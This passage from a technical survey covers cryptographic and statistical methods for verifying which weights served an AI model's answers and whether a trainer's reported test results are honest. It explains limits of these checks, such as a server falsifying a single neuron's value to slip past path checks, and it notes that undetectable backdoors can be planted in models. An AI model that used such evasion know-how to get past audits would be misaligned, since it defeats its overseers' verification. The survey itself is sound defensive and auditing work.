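where F is the agreed program, W the committed weights, x the client's question and r a random seed that the server did not choose. The seed matters because language models usually pick each word at random from several likely ones. A server that chose its own seed could try many and send the answer it liked best.

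*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one of the fastest such systems, which uses sum-check. On a single GPU, it proved all the computation for 4,096 tokens by Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds. This costs about 6.4 cents at public prices. Across the models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. The proof for Qwen2.5-32B is 135 mebibytes, and a client can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core. The proof covers every generated token, the random choices and the rule for when to stop.

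Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that they would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 answers, so the system suits only open models for now. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it can prove answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only 16 billion for each token. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely next one after a given text. It doesn't check the random choice of tokens, and a server could cut a reply short without failing the check.

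The client can ask for proofs of a random 1% of answers rather than all of them, as long as the server has to send each answer before it learns whether the client wants a proof. At Sable's speed, this would add roughly 40% to 50% to the server's computing. As with training segments, 59 randomly chosen proofs give a 95% chance of catching a server that uses another model for 5% of its answers.

The commitment in these proofs must be to the same weights as the commitment in the training certificate. Different proof systems use different kinds of commitment, so the two may differ even when the weights are identical. Anyone can compute Sable's commitment from an open model's weights. For a closed model, the trainer would have to prove that both commitments are to the same weights. Sharma's protocol lacked the same kind of link between its rows and columns.

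### Proofs about a rounded model

Sable and FlashProve replace floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers, so their proofs apply to a rounded version of the model. On Wikipedia articles, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. The drop in performance was smaller on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Rounded versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

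The server therefore has to answer with the rounded model too. If it answered with the original model and tried to prove the answer with the rounded one, the proof would usually fail. If the two models agree on 86.3% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, only about 5% of 20-token answers would match completely. Song objects that an honest provider running its normal software then could not prove some of its answers. The pattern of failures could also reveal something about the hidden parts of the computation.

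FlashProve-Next leaves the provider's software as it is. The provider records the computation, commits to it, and proves that randomly chosen blocks are correct to within the rounding error of a single operation. Each check starts from the block's recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up across blocks.

Under the default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Song chose these limits to catch wholesale cheating, such as sending a question to a cheaper model. Lowering the limit to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and make proving take 6.6 times as much work. The prototype is also slow, taking 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights, even with only 153 samples. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves only a sample of layers, and includes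 a single run on a model with 70 billion weights.

### Checking one path through the network

A much cheaper method comes from Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The server doesn't prove anything about the whole computation. It only commits to it and reveals a small part:

1. The server computes the answer and records the value of every neuron, meaning every number that one layer of the network passes to the next. It puts these values in a Merkle tree and sends the root along with the answer.
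2. The client picks a random neuron in the last layer, then a random one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
3. For each neuron on this path, the server opens its value, the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights of those connections. The weights come with proofs that they match the certified commitment.
4. The client recomputes each neuron on the path and rejects the answer if any value is wrong.

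The check at each neuron j is

a(j) = φ( Σ w(i,j) · a(i) )

where a(i) are the values that feed into it, w(i,j) are the weights and φ is a fixed function such as ReLU. If the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5 and 1, and φ is ReLU, the neuron's value must be 4.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking neurons at random places in the network. This didn't work well, because similar models behave almost identically until the later layers. A path always passes through the late layers, and it ends at the client's own question, which the server cannot change.

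For Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the server needed only 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the computation. Anchuri and colleagues also timed zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the whole computation, on the same machine:

| System | Model | What it checks | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | All the computation | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
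| Solberg (Sable) | Qwen2.5-32B | All the computation for 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | The next token after 1,024 others | 58.8 seconds | 18.8 MB | About 21 seconds |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | One random path | About 6 milliseconds | 3.4 MB | 12 milliseconds |

The path test reliably detected a different model. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5%. The neurons' values differed measurably on every path they tried, by about 0.013 on average in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last. They also simulated a server that uses a substitute model and then invents neuron values to fit the certified weights. In about 3.5 million path checks, the invented values never came close to passing.

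These results don't rule out better attacks. A server could run the certified model but falsify one neuron's value in a layer of 4,096. A random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including that neuron, so the client would need to check about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues say that the detection rate for such changes can be very low in language models, and they leave full protection as an open problem. The client also has to tolerate rounding differences, so a lightly compressed copy of the certified model might pass. Each proof also reveals some weights and neuron values, so using the method on a closed model would require further protection.

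### Sharing the work of each answer

Freivalds' check avoids the need for proofs. Suppose the server computes y = Wx for an n × n matrix W. The client chooses a secret random vector r and computes s = rW in advance. When the server sends y, the client checks that r · y = s · x. For n = 10,000, this takes 20,000 multiplications, compared with 100 million for computing Wx.

*Maverick* (2026; not the Llama model) uses prepared values of this kind. The client leaves the large matrix products to the server and does other parts of the computation itself, so the server does no extra work for the check. The client needs at most about 7 gigabytes of memory, and renewing the prepared values takes about 1.5 seconds. But the client has to take part in producing every token and needs access to parts of the weights, which the owner of a closed model is unlikely to allow.

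### Recomputing some of the answers

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can check some of the server's answers by recomputing them. It can't reject every answer that differs from its own because, as Badash and colleagues note, differences between GPUs affect a model's answers as well as its training. One different token can also change everything after it.

*DiFR* (2025) treats the problem as a statistical test. The provider declares the model, precision, sampling settings and seed. The auditor runs the provider's text through its own copy of the declared model and scores each token, for example by how close it came to being the token that copy would have chosen. Rounding differences should cause only occasional near misses, while a different model or more coarsely rounded weights should produce a pattern of lower scores. The auditor can tell these cases apart more reliably over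 many tokens than from a single answer.

This takes the server almost no extra work, and takes the auditor about as much work as producing the answers it repeats. But Song points out that the auditor needs the weights, the seed and all the text the model received, including any hidden instructions. A customer of a closed service has only its own question. For such customers, Jin and colleagues propose the same method as for fine-tuning, in which a secure enclave repeats a few blocks of the computation. If the customer trusts the enclave's manufacturer, an enclave could also run the whole model and sign its answers, as in hardware attestation of training.

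### Measuring performance with the trainer's help

Once the client knows which weights are in use, it may want to know how well they perform on its own cases. A large test can be expensive if, for example, a hospital needs a radiologist to grade every diagnosis. Couteau and colleagues' simplest protocol, which counts records in a dataset, also works here. The client draws random cases, the trainer runs the model on them and reports a grade for every answer, and the client repeats a randomly chosen few of these evaluations.

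To shift the average by g, the trainer has to misreport at least a fraction g of the results, so the client again needs about 1/g² cases but only about 1/g evaluations. For g = 0.02, this means about 2,500 cases and 50 evaluations, but these figures leave out constants, which are not small. To estimate the model's accuracy to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, the client needs about 18,400 cases. If the trainer misreports 1% of them, the client has a 95% chance of catching at least one false result by repeating 299 evaluations. This is still about one-sixtieth of the work the radiologist would have if the hospital ran the whole test alone.

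The trainer can't reduce the number of cases the client has to draw. Suppose the trainer claims that the model is right 80% of the time, but the true figure is 76%. A dishonest trainer can send the same messages an honest one would send if the claim were true, so only the client's own cases can reveal the difference. Telling the two rates apart takes on the order of 1/g² random cases, where g is the gap between them. The proof by Couteau and colleagues covers any number of messages and any amount of help from the trainer, but not claims close to 0% or 100%. For example, if the trainer claims that the model never makes a certain mistake, about 150 cases without that mistake are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 2%.

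The same method can compare groups of patients, for example to see whether the model makes more mistakes on women than on men. Small groups require larger samples. If a group makes up 1% of patients, the client has to draw about 100 random patients for each one from that group.

### Artificial cases and a public test

If a program can generate the test cases, the client no longer has to draw 1/g² of them itself. The client and the trainer agree on the program, and the client sends a short seed that determines the whole list. The trainer evaluates all the cases, and the client generates only the 1/g or so whose evaluations it wants to repeat.

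Many auditors can also share one test. The trainer first fixes the model, the program and the grading rules, and a later lottery draw determines the seed. The trainer evaluates the cases once, and each auditor chooses a few to repeat. The trainer must not know in advance which cases an auditor will choose.

The result applies to the artificial cases, which may differ from real patients. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is τ, the model's accuracy on real patients can differ from the measured value by up to τ. The protocol doesn't measure this distance, and measuring it could require more real cases than were saved by using artificial ones.

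### When the graders honestly disagree

Two radiologists may grade the same diagnosis differently, and two people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, so the client can't reject the trainer's report at the first difference. Couteau and colleagues let κ be the largest average disagreement that the parties expect from honest graders. For yes-or-no grades, the average disagreement is the share of cases on which the graders differ.

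Suppose g is 2% and κ is 0.5%. If the trainer is honest, at most 0.5% of the client's grades should differ from the reported ones. If the trainer's claim is off by more than 2%, at least 1.5% should differ, because honest disagreement can account for only 0.5 of the 2 points. The client can reject the report if more than 1% of the repeated grades differ, after allowing for chance.

Disagreement reduces the usable margin from g to

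η = g − 2κ

In the example, η is 1%. Leaving out constants again, the number of cases the client needs grows from about 1/g² (2,500) to 1/η² (10,000), and the number of evaluations from about 1/g (50) to g/η² (200). If the graders disagreed on 1% of cases, η would be zero and the protocol would no longer work.

This limit is serious for subjective questions. If two graders differ on 10% of a chatbot's answers, the client can't detect a false claim about the average unless the claim is off by more than 20 percentage points. Clearer grading rules may help the client more than a larger sample.

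### Proving a test result for secret weights

The protocol of Couteau and colleagues assumes that the model stays the same during the test and that the client can run it. A trainer who keeps the weights secret may allow neither the client nor an auditor to do so. zkLLMPoT, the system that Liang and colleagues presented in October 2026, replaces the client's own evaluation with a zero-knowledge proof:

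1. The auditor decides what to measure, for example the average loss, and which values it will accept.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks test sequences and reveals them.
4. The trainer computes the loss on these sequences and proves that the committed weights produce it.

The order prevents the trainer from adjusting the model to the test. For one sequence of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. For the smaller models, committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes, but the trainer does this only once. Liang and colleagues estimated the proving times by adding up measurements of individual operations on artificial data, so a complete proof could take longer. Like Sable's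 proofs, these proofs apply to a rounded copy of the weights.

The result for a single sequence is weak evidence of a model's average performance. An auditor could combine the two methods by having the trainer report results for thousands of sequences and then asking for proofs of a few hundred chosen at random. At 50 seconds each, 299 proofs would take about four hours on one GPU.

Despite its name, short for "zero-knowledge proof of training", zkLLMPoT proves a model's loss on given text, not which data the trainer used. Liang and colleagues cite results in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could set a threshold of 1.1 and confirm that a model's loss was below it. But other biomedical text, including text the trainer had no right to use, might have the same effect. The auditor can also ask for the loss on one disputed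 record. The proof makes that number reliable but doesn't show how low the loss would have been without the record, so the objection to membership inference applies here too.

Good test results can't rule out hidden behaviour either. Cryptographers proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test of a model's behaviour can detect. Test results therefore can't replace evidence about the training itself.
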